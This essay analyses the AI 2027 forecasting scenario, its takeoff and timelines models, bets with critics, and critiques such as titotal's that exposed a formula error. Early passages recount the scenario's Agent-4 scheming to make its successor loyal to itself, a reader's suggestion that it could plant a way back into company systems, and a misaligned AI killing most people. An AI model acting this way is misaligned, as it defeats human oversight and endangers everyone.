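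In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 becomes a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because coding is not the only bottleneck. By September, Agent-4 does AI research better than any human and makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence arrives in December.

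In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains its AIs in a way that rewards success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and one of them, Agent-4, ends up with goals of its own. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this but no proof, and an insider leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

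In the "race" ending they carry on. The AIs gradually come to run companies and governments, and in 2028 robots begin building more robots very quickly. The United States and China agree to merge their AIs' goals, without realising that both AIs are misaligned, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and it works.

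The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They included the other ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which the safety problem took longer than two or three months to solve, but they could not make the international politics believable.

### Which parts the authors would defend

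The authors considered their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest. For those years they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the LessWrong version, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the progress they described in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. That year's progress might therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

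Before AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

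AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The authors seem to have meant the situation at that point, in which an American company has automated coding, China has stolen the AI, and no government has yet intervened in a major way. They cannot have meant the date, since their own medians for a Superhuman Coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. If that situation arose in 2029, a grader would have to mark the situation right and the date wrong.

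### The forecasts behind the story

AI 2027 has supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals that AIs might develop. The computing forecast came early and went almost directly into the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, and Lifland said that they mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. A critic could therefore show that one of these two models was wrong without refuting the team's original reasons for choosing 2027.

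The simpler version of the timelines forecast extends METR's time horizon. It starts from AI that succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and puts a Superhuman Coder at a little over a year. Twelve doublings turn 30 minutes into 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. At a steady four months per doubling, counted from April 2025, that would take until April 2029. But the authors expected each doubling to be 15% quicker than the one before, which gives

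4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / 0.15 ≈ 23 months

or March 2027, the month in the story. That one assumption brings the date forward by two years.

For takeoff, the authors first estimated how long each step would take if humans did all the work without extra computing power, then divided that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, collected their median estimates, shown in the second and third columns below. If the speed-up grows exponentially from a to b during a step, as the authors assumed for the first one, the step takes (1/a − 1/b)/ln(b/a) of the human-only time. The fourth column applies this formula.

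| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up, start to end | Calculated time | Time in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.1 months | 5 months |
| To an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1 month |

In AI 2027, work that would take humans about 117 years takes less than ten months. The step that would take humans longest is completed in the least time, so the forecast depends heavily on the largest and least familiar speed-ups.

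### What the offer paid for

| What a critic had to do | Payment |
|---|---|
| Find an error | $100 |
| Change the authors' minds on an important forecast, enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario | At least $250 |
| Write a high-quality alternative scenario | $2,500 |
| Disagree about a forecast | A bet, on terms to be agreed |

These sums are tiny compared with the $500,000 the Future Fund had offered for moving one probability from 20% to 10%. An offer of $250 would hardly have motivated a critic who could change the AI Futures Project's view of 2027. The group offered more for an alternative scenario and named three existing ones that would have qualified, including *A History of The Future*. Those examples probably helped entrants more than a definition of "high-quality" would have. The group decided what deserved payment. It later made $500 awards for criticism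 of its timelines model, and several people submitted alternative scenarios.

A programmer commenting on the LessWrong version prompted an early correction. The charts beside the story placed the coding agents of mid-2025 at the bottom of the human professional range. The programmer objected that current agents were useless on real codebases, and that the contractors METR had timed were much slower than professionals working on their own code. Kokotajlo largely agreed about the agents, and Lifland lowered the charts so that AI stayed below the professional range until December 2025, but the scenario still had the Superhuman Coder arriving in March 2027.

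### Two bets, and the question behind the others

A few weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues had a pile of offers and had confirmed two bets.

| | Diego Basch | Jan Kulveit |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's position | No Superhuman Coder by the end of 2028 | AI 2027 will not be as accurate as *What 2026 looks like* |
| If the critic is right | Basch gets $100 | Kulveit gets $100 |
| If the critic is wrong | The authors get $100 | The authors get $800 |
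| Date | End of 2028 | April 2028 |
| Judges | Guillermo Rauch, a software executive | Some of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the top three AIs at the time |

We can infer little about how sceptical Basch is from even odds, because a person would expect to gain by accepting them whether they gave a Superhuman Coder a 45% chance or a 1% chance. The odds were roughly fair for the author with the earliest median, 2028, and poor for anyone whose median was 2030.

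To meet the resolution criterion, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. But only the company would have those figures, so Rauch may have to rely on indirect evidence.

Kulveit risked $800 to win $100, which makes sense only for someone at least 89% confident of winning. The authors profit on average if AI 2027 has more than an 11% chance of matching the older story. The post announcing the bet nevertheless includes a complaint that Kokotajlo was practically giving Kulveit money. Alexander wrote or co-wrote that post, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*. If the complaint was serious, at least one member of the team thought the chance was below 11%.

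That admission is less damaging than it sounds. The 2021 story mostly covered years of gradual change, whereas AI 2027 predicts an intelligence explosion in the middle of the period being judged. If the explosion doesn't happen in 2027, dozens of claims about that year will all be wrong. There is also no agreed way to measure accuracy, and graders of the 2021 story have already disagreed about how well it did.

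Most of the other offers also depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and ten bets on that question provide hardly more information than one. The authors therefore asked for conditional bets, of the form "if there is an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, X will happen", which are void if the condition fails. Two people who disagree completely about dates could still bet on whether the maker of a Superhuman Coder will keep it from the public for three months, if one is built by the end of 2028. It is hard to find sceptics willing to make such bets, because someone who gives the condition a 5% chance expects to get the stake back 19 times out of 20 without learning anything.

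A bet can be written so that anyone can settle it from public figures, but it may then fail to test what matters. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Those thresholds leave little to argue about, but AI companies' share prices could halve without triggering any of them.

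### Why winning later may be worth little

As with a bet on interest rates, a believer who wins may be dead, or too rich to care, when the money arrives. Suppose a dollar won in that future is worth w times as much to the believer as a dollar lost in an ordinary one. At even stakes, a believer who gives the event probability p gains on average only if

p × w > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + w)

If w = 1, a believer should accept an even bet when they think the event is more than 50% likely. The threshold rises to 77% if w = 0.3 and to 91% if w = 0.1. A believer who puts the event at 70% may therefore sensibly refuse an even bet, so the refusal is poor evidence of private doubt. Refusing a conditional bet on what follows an intelligence explosion is even weaker evidence, because such bets pay out only in futures where money may have lost its value.

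Paying the believer first avoids the problem but turns the bet into a loan. If a sceptic paid $1,000 in April 2025 and the believer owed $2,000 at the end of 2028 unless the event had happened, the interest would be about 20% a year. A believer who can borrow from a bank at 10% should do that instead. One reader of AI 2027, who offered a bet on the EA Forum, replied that a believer should first take all the bank loans available at better rates, then take the bet as well. The reader accepted that betting would not work for people certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, but thought such certainty extreme.

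Neither Basch nor Kulveit had to pay first. The bets involved so little money that they served mainly to record predictions on which both sides had staked their reputations.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, a software engineer, thought the speed-ups in the takeoff forecast were too large to believe. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up when part of a job stays slow:

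overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the original work that AI cannot speed up, and s is the speed-up of the rest. If AI does 99% of AI research 1,000 times faster and the remaining 1% takes as long as before, research as a whole goes 91 times faster. However fast the 99% becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 100. A speed-up of 25 is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at human speed. For a speed-up of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or about one minute in a 40-hour week.

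Newman expected more than that to stay slow, because AI research also includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and consulting experts in other fields. AI 2027 had argued that an AI with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could make up for slow work elsewhere. Newman agreed that this could happen to some extent, but doubted it would work across so many different activities.

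Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. By definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher does the whole job better than the best humans, including any parts that would otherwise be bottlenecks, and works 30 times faster. So even if it were only as good as people at the 1% of the work that is hardest to speed up, it would finish that 1% in a thirtieth of the time, and the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 100 times to 3,000 times.

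Greenblatt thought the serious obstacle was computing power for experiments, since thinking faster does not make chips run faster. A better researcher could learn more from the same chips, and Greenblatt guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses them ten times as well as the median one. By simple extrapolation, an AI that was ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would use them 100 times as well as the best employee. This extends a guess about differences between people to an AI far more capable than any person, so it is weak support for a 250-fold speed-up, let alone a 2,000-fold one. Greenblatt also thought the authors' speed-ups were too high and their human-only times somewhat too long, and expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall.

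In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the objection as originally stated. But if a Superhuman AI Researcher has to be good at nearly everything, building the first one may take longer. The authors' definition moved the difficulty from after the milestone to before it. Newman's new cruxes were how quickly AI improves at messy tasks that nobody can easily check, and what work goes into building a model in the first place. Lifland admitted putting little effort into defining that range of work, but expected AI to improve fairly evenly across it.

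Newman had also pointed out that large projects tend to run late. One author called this a reasonable criticism. Another gave it little weight because their own median forecast for AGI had moved from about 2060 to 2031 in three years, and allowing for extra delays would have made the old forecast even worse.

Newman proposed measuring the share of AI research tasks that AI speeds up by 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times. Gains across a steadily wider range of tasks would support AI 2027, while large gains confined to a few tasks would support Newman. This is a good leading indicator, but someone must first list the tasks, and most of the data belong to the companies. Newman had no comparable test for whether better judgment was getting more out of the same computing power.

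### One leading company or several

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed with most of the scenario, including its speed and danger. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms called it very wrong to assume a single leader three or more months ahead, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, which helps rivals keep catching up. Harms predicted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would all have agents comparable to Agent-1 by the end of 2025, though perhaps only internally.

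The authors replied that most industries have a leader, even if only by a few months, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a large one. On their numbers this is true, since a company progressing at 25 times the normal rate would cover in two months what used to take four years. But the authors assume the explosion in their reply and say little about whether discoveries would leak just as quickly.

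Of all the early critics, Harms gave the most predictions that outsiders could check.

| Subject | AI 2027 | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over American rivals, January 2027 | At least three months | Less than two months |
| Public access to an AI like Agent-2 | OpenBrain withholds its own, and rivals release something close in July 2027 | On sale by May 2027 |
| AI among the US administration's priorities, February 2027 | Second | Not second, except perhaps at the Defense Department |
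| China, August 2027 | Two months behind | Possibly level or ahead |

Harms gave no probabilities for these, and there is no public Agent-2 to compare real models with. Still, the dates are close and the two sides expect different things.

Harms also found the story unrealistically smooth, with no surprise war, scandal or law to interrupt it, and predicted that readers would later call it too fast for that reason. The authors gave a similar answer to a writer called Yitzi, whose rival scenario delays the explosion with a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest. If these events were independent and each had a 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, while the chance of all three would be under 3%.

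Harms regarded the slowdown ending as an exercise in hope. Wei Dai, another reader, asked why Agent-4 would let OpenBrain catch it and cut off its shared memory, when it ran the company's cybersecurity and could have planted a way back in. Kokotajlo suggested that Agent-4 might be poor at office politics, or that the committee might act out of its sight, but he agreed that the objection was good. The objection makes the slowdown ending less plausible, and nobody can test it before something like Agent-4 exists.

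### Commercial and political brakes

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that fast progress creates its own resistance. A company that grows explosively becomes a large service provider and loses its talent for invention. Its customers also compete with its researchers for chips. An agent that works twice as long and has twice as many users needs four times the computing power, which is more than a year's efficiency gains would offset. Frightened voters also demand restrictions, and Leicht thought it extremely likely that American politicians would respond.

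The authors accepted all three effects but expected the intelligence explosion to last only about a year and to happen mostly out of public view. Leicht had anticipated this reply and argued that investors would not keep paying without seeing AI succeed in the wider economy. The authors thought private demonstrations would satisfy investors, and cited Safe Superintelligence, a company with a $30 billion valuation and no product. This comparison is weak because in AI 2027, OpenBrain has already spent $100 billion on one network of data centres by late 2025. Their better argument is that most of the chips would already be in place when the explosion began.

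Leicht declined to say how long the delay would be, so no particular date can count against the argument. It can still be checked against other evidence, such as the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run its AI researchers and 25% for experiments in June 2027. If a real company had to use most of its chips to serve paying users, that would support Leicht's argument.

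Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, raised a narrower commercial objection. He calculated that American tariffs could add 15 to 17% to the cost of an advanced AI data centre. AI 2027's authors replied that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 16% increase in cost is equivalent to about six weeks of growth.

AI 2027 makes a claim about public opinion that a poll can settle. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the scenario underestimated how angry people would be about AI that can hack on its own. The authors stood by their forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027, since climate change had just scored 1%. In the scenario, the figure reaches 20% in October 2027, after the leak to the New York Times, so a grader will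 need to check the month as well as the year.

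## The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model and what it changed

The most detailed criticism of AI 2027 was about its timelines model. One of the team later guessed that the model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers had read it. Peter Johnson worked through the code in spring 2025, and in June a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique almost as long as the model's own write-up. The AI Futures Project paid each of these two outsiders $500.

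### The two methods

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. It used two methods, one of which also drew on estimates from forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and worked part-time at METR.

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend from the best model of March 2025, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, to calculate how long the horizon will take to reach the length needed for a Superhuman Coder. The inputs are below, with 80% ranges in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, at 2,000 hours per year.

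| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is faster than exponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that it is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% |
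| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a Superhuman Coder | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) |

Each run of the simulation draws a random value for every input that has a range, usually from a lognormal distribution, in which a value twice the median is as likely as a value half the median. It also picks one of the three growth patterns at random. It uses these to calculate how many months of progress are needed at the 2024 pace, then adds the time for making the AI cheaper and faster. Thousands of runs give a spread of dates, and the forecast is their median.

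Each run also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's central estimate was that AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a Superhuman Coder existed. Better algorithms accounted for about half of all AI progress, and more computing power, which AI would not speed up, accounted for the other half. The overall pace would therefore rise from 1.05 to 4.75 times that of 2024. The simulation moves forward one day at a time, and each day covers more of the required months of progress as the pace rises. It then subtracts the time by which internal models are ahead of public ones, because METR's trend describes public models.

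The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has scored both people and models. The best model scored about 0.6 in early 2025, and AI 2027 put the best human at about 1.5. It estimated when AI would reach 1.5, and then how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would be needed to get from that AI to a Superhuman Coder. Its median estimates were as follows.

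| What AI would still have to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this cheaply and fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
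| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation shortens these totals in the same way, to allow for help from AI. Most of the estimates are guesses about skills nobody could yet measure. Lifland later found an error in the reasoning behind the estimate of 6.9 months for cost and speed, which should have been about 8 months on one dataset and 22 on another.

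With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a Superhuman Coder was August 2027 using the time-horizon method and December 2028 using the other method, which Lifland trusted more. FutureSearch's median was 2032. Lifland's overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

Both critics concentrated on the runs in which the horizon grows faster than exponentially. In those runs each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The write-up gave no equation for this, so titotal derived one. Let T₀ be the time for the first doubling and α the fraction by which each later doubling is shorter. The time for n doublings is then a geometric series:

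t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

After n doublings, a horizon that began at H₀ has grown to H₀ × 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon grows without limit as the term in brackets shrinks towards zero. It becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, which is 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

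| Time since the start | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/α, so the curve becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts. Johnson showed how odd the results could be by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. Under the formula alone, starting 60 billion times lower delays a ten-year horizon by only eight months, from month 37 to month 45. If the doubling time stayed constant, the delay would be more than 13 years.

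Lifland first replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 hardly showed insensitivity, but then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short. The AI Futures Project's full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (late 2025), argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 36 doublings further back on the same curve, where a single doubling takes 16 years and the horizon takes more than 160 years to become infinite.

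That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it does less to justify how the model behaves under ordinary disagreements. Lifland and Jurkovic differed about 80-fold on how long a horizon a Superhuman Coder needs. That would make a difference of 29 months under steady doubling, but it makes a difference of less than eight on the faster curve. Whether a run used the faster curve therefore mattered far more than what Lifland and Jurkovic thought a Superhuman Coder had to be able to do.

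Johnson also pointed out that these runs largely determined the median. If 45% of runs finish early because they use the faster curve, the median is reached when another 5% have finished, which takes only the quickest eleventh of the rest. A reader of titotal's critique noticed the strange consequence that more uncertainty about the exponential runs would make the median earlier, because the quickest of them would finish even sooner.

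The AI 2027 timelines model gave α no range, which titotal thought extraordinary for such an influential number. Under the model's formula, the horizon reaches ten years after 51 months if α is 5%, 37 months if it is 10% and 28 months if it is 15%. But when Lifland added a range for α in May 2025, the median moved by only a month, presumably because higher and lower values roughly cancelled out. Omitting the range therefore affected how certain the forecast looked more than it affected the central date.

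### The error in the speed-up

The code error was in the adjustment for AI's help with research. Let x be the share of the way from early 2025 to a Superhuman Coder, so that x runs from 0 to 1. With Lifland's central estimates, the published code calculated the speed-up of algorithmic progress as

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ˣ

Lifland had meant to write

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ˣ

The published and intended versions both start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway the published version gives 3.06 and the intended one 1.87. The simulation therefore overstated AI's contribution in the years before a Superhuman Coder.

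titotal found the problem through a backcast, which means running a forecasting model on past dates to see whether it reproduces what happened. Run backwards with Jurkovic's central estimates, the published formula gave a speed-up of about 0.6 in 2022. Since 1 means no help from AI, this would mean that AI had been slowing research down. It also contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. titotal took this as a sign that the equation itself was badly chosen, and calculated that making it fit the past would mean cutting Jurkovic's final speed-up from 5.5 to 1.17. The authors realised instead that the code did not do what Lifland had intended. In the intended version only AI's contribution, the part above 1, grows exponentially, so the speed-up can never fall below 1.

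The intended formula gives a later date than the published one. Suppose a Superhuman Coder is 60 months of progress away at the 2024 pace, roughly the model's median, and only half of progress speeds up. Those 60 months then take about 31 months with the published formula and 39 with the intended one. In the model's full simulation, the difference was about nine months.

The correction also improved some of the backcasts. The AI Futures Project compared the corrected speed-up with six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had helped, and found a reasonable match. All six were members of the team, its trainees or people who had co-written the model, so the comparison tested the model against its makers' beliefs rather than against measurements. For time horizons, the faster-than-exponential curve now fitted METR's past data much better, while the exponential one fitted it worse.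 The team admitted that the better fit was largely luck, since it had run no backcasts before publishing, and that running them would have exposed the error.

They also argued that backcasts should not count for too much, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties. That is a fair reason not to demand a close fit, but it doesn't justify skipping backcasts altogether. In this case, it took a critic working in spare time to find a nine-month mistake by running one. The group's replacement model, released in December 2025, starts its simulation in 2012.

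Correcting the formula also weakens one of Johnson's objections. METR had found that horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months over the longer period, and AI 2027 gave this as one reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. Johnson objected that this counted the acceleration twice, because the model already had AI speeding up research, which could explain it. This was a serious problem under the published formula, in which the pace of progress nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Under the intended formula, AI had raised the overall pace by only about 5%, far too little to halve the doubling time.

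### How far the median moved

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The table gives each change's effect on the median, in months. The effects do not add up exactly to the totals because each comes from a separate set of random runs.

| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
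| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Faster-than-exponential growth may begin later | +5 | −1 |
| A range for the share of progress due to software | +3 | +2 |
| A higher central estimate for that share | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| A range for α | +1 | +1 |
| Total change | +18 | +15 |

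The largest change replaced the assumption that doubling the speed of research doubles the speed of progress. The new version assumes that each doubling of total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress, so each further step takes twice as much effort as the last. This offsets part of the speedup from AI's help.

Johnson's suggestions moved the median of the time-horizon method by about 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the formula error that titotal exposed then moved it another nine months, to November 2029. Johnson's suggestions had the larger effect, although titotal's critique became much better known. The chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

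When titotal's critique came out, Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that it would not significantly move their overall median, though Lifland later added that it plausibly would. In the full reply they called the final change substantial but normal for a young field, and gave two examples from other people's work. A forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI had put the computing cost of running transformative AI eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought was far off. Correcting some inputs to a model by Tom Davidson had moved its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Both examples suggest that mistakes in this field do not always favour early dates. They also suggest that a new model's date could easily be wrong by several years for reasons its makers have not noticed, which was much of titotal's point.

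A 30% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 is high enough to make that year plausible, which is what AI 2027 needed. But anyone who had read the original result as making it more likely than not should have changed their mind.

### The benchmark that set no dates

titotal thought the benchmarks-and-gaps method was in many ways the worse of the two. Its first step fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores. Such a curve levels off somewhere, but early data reveal very little about where. When titotal let the data decide, the curve levelled off near the scores AI already had, so AI would never reach 1.5. The authors had instead assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, which put the date in 2026.

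They defended the assumption, reasonably, on the grounds that people had already scored well above the ceiling in titotal's fit. But the simulation used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand, not the fitted date. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first criticized the write-up for omitting these ranges, then withdrew the criticism when the authors pointed to the table that contained them.

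The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their judgment and that they had good reasons to adjust it, and they added a clarifying sentence to the write-up. They basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed a lack of time, and left it out of the replacement model. They also conceded that one of Lifland's later estimates might be inconsistent with the rest of the simulation, because it assumed horizons would be doubling every three months at a stage when the faster curve had them doubling about every five weeks.

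### The graph that did not come from the model

A graph on AI 2027's website showed a curve rising through the time horizons of past models and reaching a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. titotal asked Lifland about the curve and learned that the timelines model had not produced it. The caption gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the simulation used 10%. The graph also put the latest model's horizon at 30 minutes, although METR had measured 15, and left out the two oldest models, which fitted the curve badly.

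This mattered because the AI 2027 team had begun to use the graph as a test. When OpenAI released new models in April 2025, Alexander wrote that their horizons landed on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo said the new data seemed consistent with that curve but warned that it was far too early to tell.

Lifland had planned to plot a real run of the simulation but ran out of time. The AI Futures Project apologised and reported that it had found another error in the graph. The code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The published curve was at the fringe of the simulated runs that reached a Superhuman Coder in March 2027.

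The AI 2027 team still thought titotal had overestimated the importance of the mistake. The graph's curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new AI systems that matched the graph were ahead of the model, and the team had understated its own case. This is correct, but as the team acknowledged, the comparison supports faster growth in general rather than growth that keeps accelerating. Publishing the wrong curve also left outsiders without a fixed prediction to check. If the curve had later proved wrong, the team could have replied, also correctly, that the graph had never been the forecast.

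### Different curves through the same points

METR's data covered 11 models at the time. titotal fitted two curves to them, the type used in the AI 2027 model and a different one, both with three parameters and faster-than-exponential growth. The curves fitted the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to trust, while endorsing none of them. The table gives the dates on which each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought necessary.

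| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, including help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's alternative, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

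The AI 2027 team said that they liked this part of the critique and that it would have fit on their own blog. They answered that people should publish more such attempts, and they praised titotal for writing a rival scenario, "Slopworld".

The first two curves in the table have already proved much too fast. A horizon of 1.5 months is 240 working hours, but the longest that METR had reported for a public model by November 2026 was 27 hours, even at the easier 50% success rate. The curves in the middle of the table are harder to tell apart, and they give the dates people disagree about most.

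### Why the authors kept the faster curve

The authors' original reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth were weak, and one of them supported the opposite conclusion. They had suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, with the delay falling from about seven months for GPT-4 to one month for the later Grok 3, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal replied that if older models were ready long before their release, progress from them to the newest models took longer than the time between their release dates, so growth was slower than it looked. The authors withdrew the argument.

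The AI 2027 forecasters became more confident that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. In the late 2025 reply, Lifland wrote that the original 45% chance of such growth had been too low. The first of two arguments for it is based on how METR measures tasks, which is by the time they take people rather than by absolute difficulty. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would therefore succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such an AI, growth must be faster than exponential at some point before then. METR's researchers had made the same argument when they introduced the time horizon.

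titotal doubted that infinite horizons made sense, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. A reader answered that the AI would get more time too. Lifland offered a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. They could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If they can recognise success and each attempt is independent, they need only a 1.6% chance per attempt to succeed 80% of the time overall, because 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8. A superintelligence should do better than that.

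The second argument is that later doublings of task length should be easier because they depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which an AI has to acquire piece by piece, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes more of the same general abilities, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Improvements in those abilities help with every part of a long project.

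titotal expected the opposite for current AI, because there are far more examples to learn from for short tasks than for year-long ones. titotal also worked out what the curve implies at the far end, where the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. The simulation accounts for AI's help with research separately, so this jump would have to come from five weeks of ordinary progress by human researchers. It is hard to say what they could discover in that time that would have such an effect.

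The argument from infinite horizons is sound if an AI with an infinite horizon is possible, but it doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach several years, which would be too late to affect the date of a Superhuman Coder. Lifland's own intuitions suggest that the published curve became faster than exponential too early. Lifland estimated how much easier doublings become as tasks get longer, without looking at what the answers would imply for the model. The answers implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. Lifland expected the effect to become substantial somewhere between weeks and months.

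The May revision had already moved in this direction. It gave a 25% chance that the faster growth had begun by the start of the simulation, with the cumulative chance rising to about 90% over time. titotal found the delay bizarre, but a delayed start fits the argument from skills better than the original curve did.

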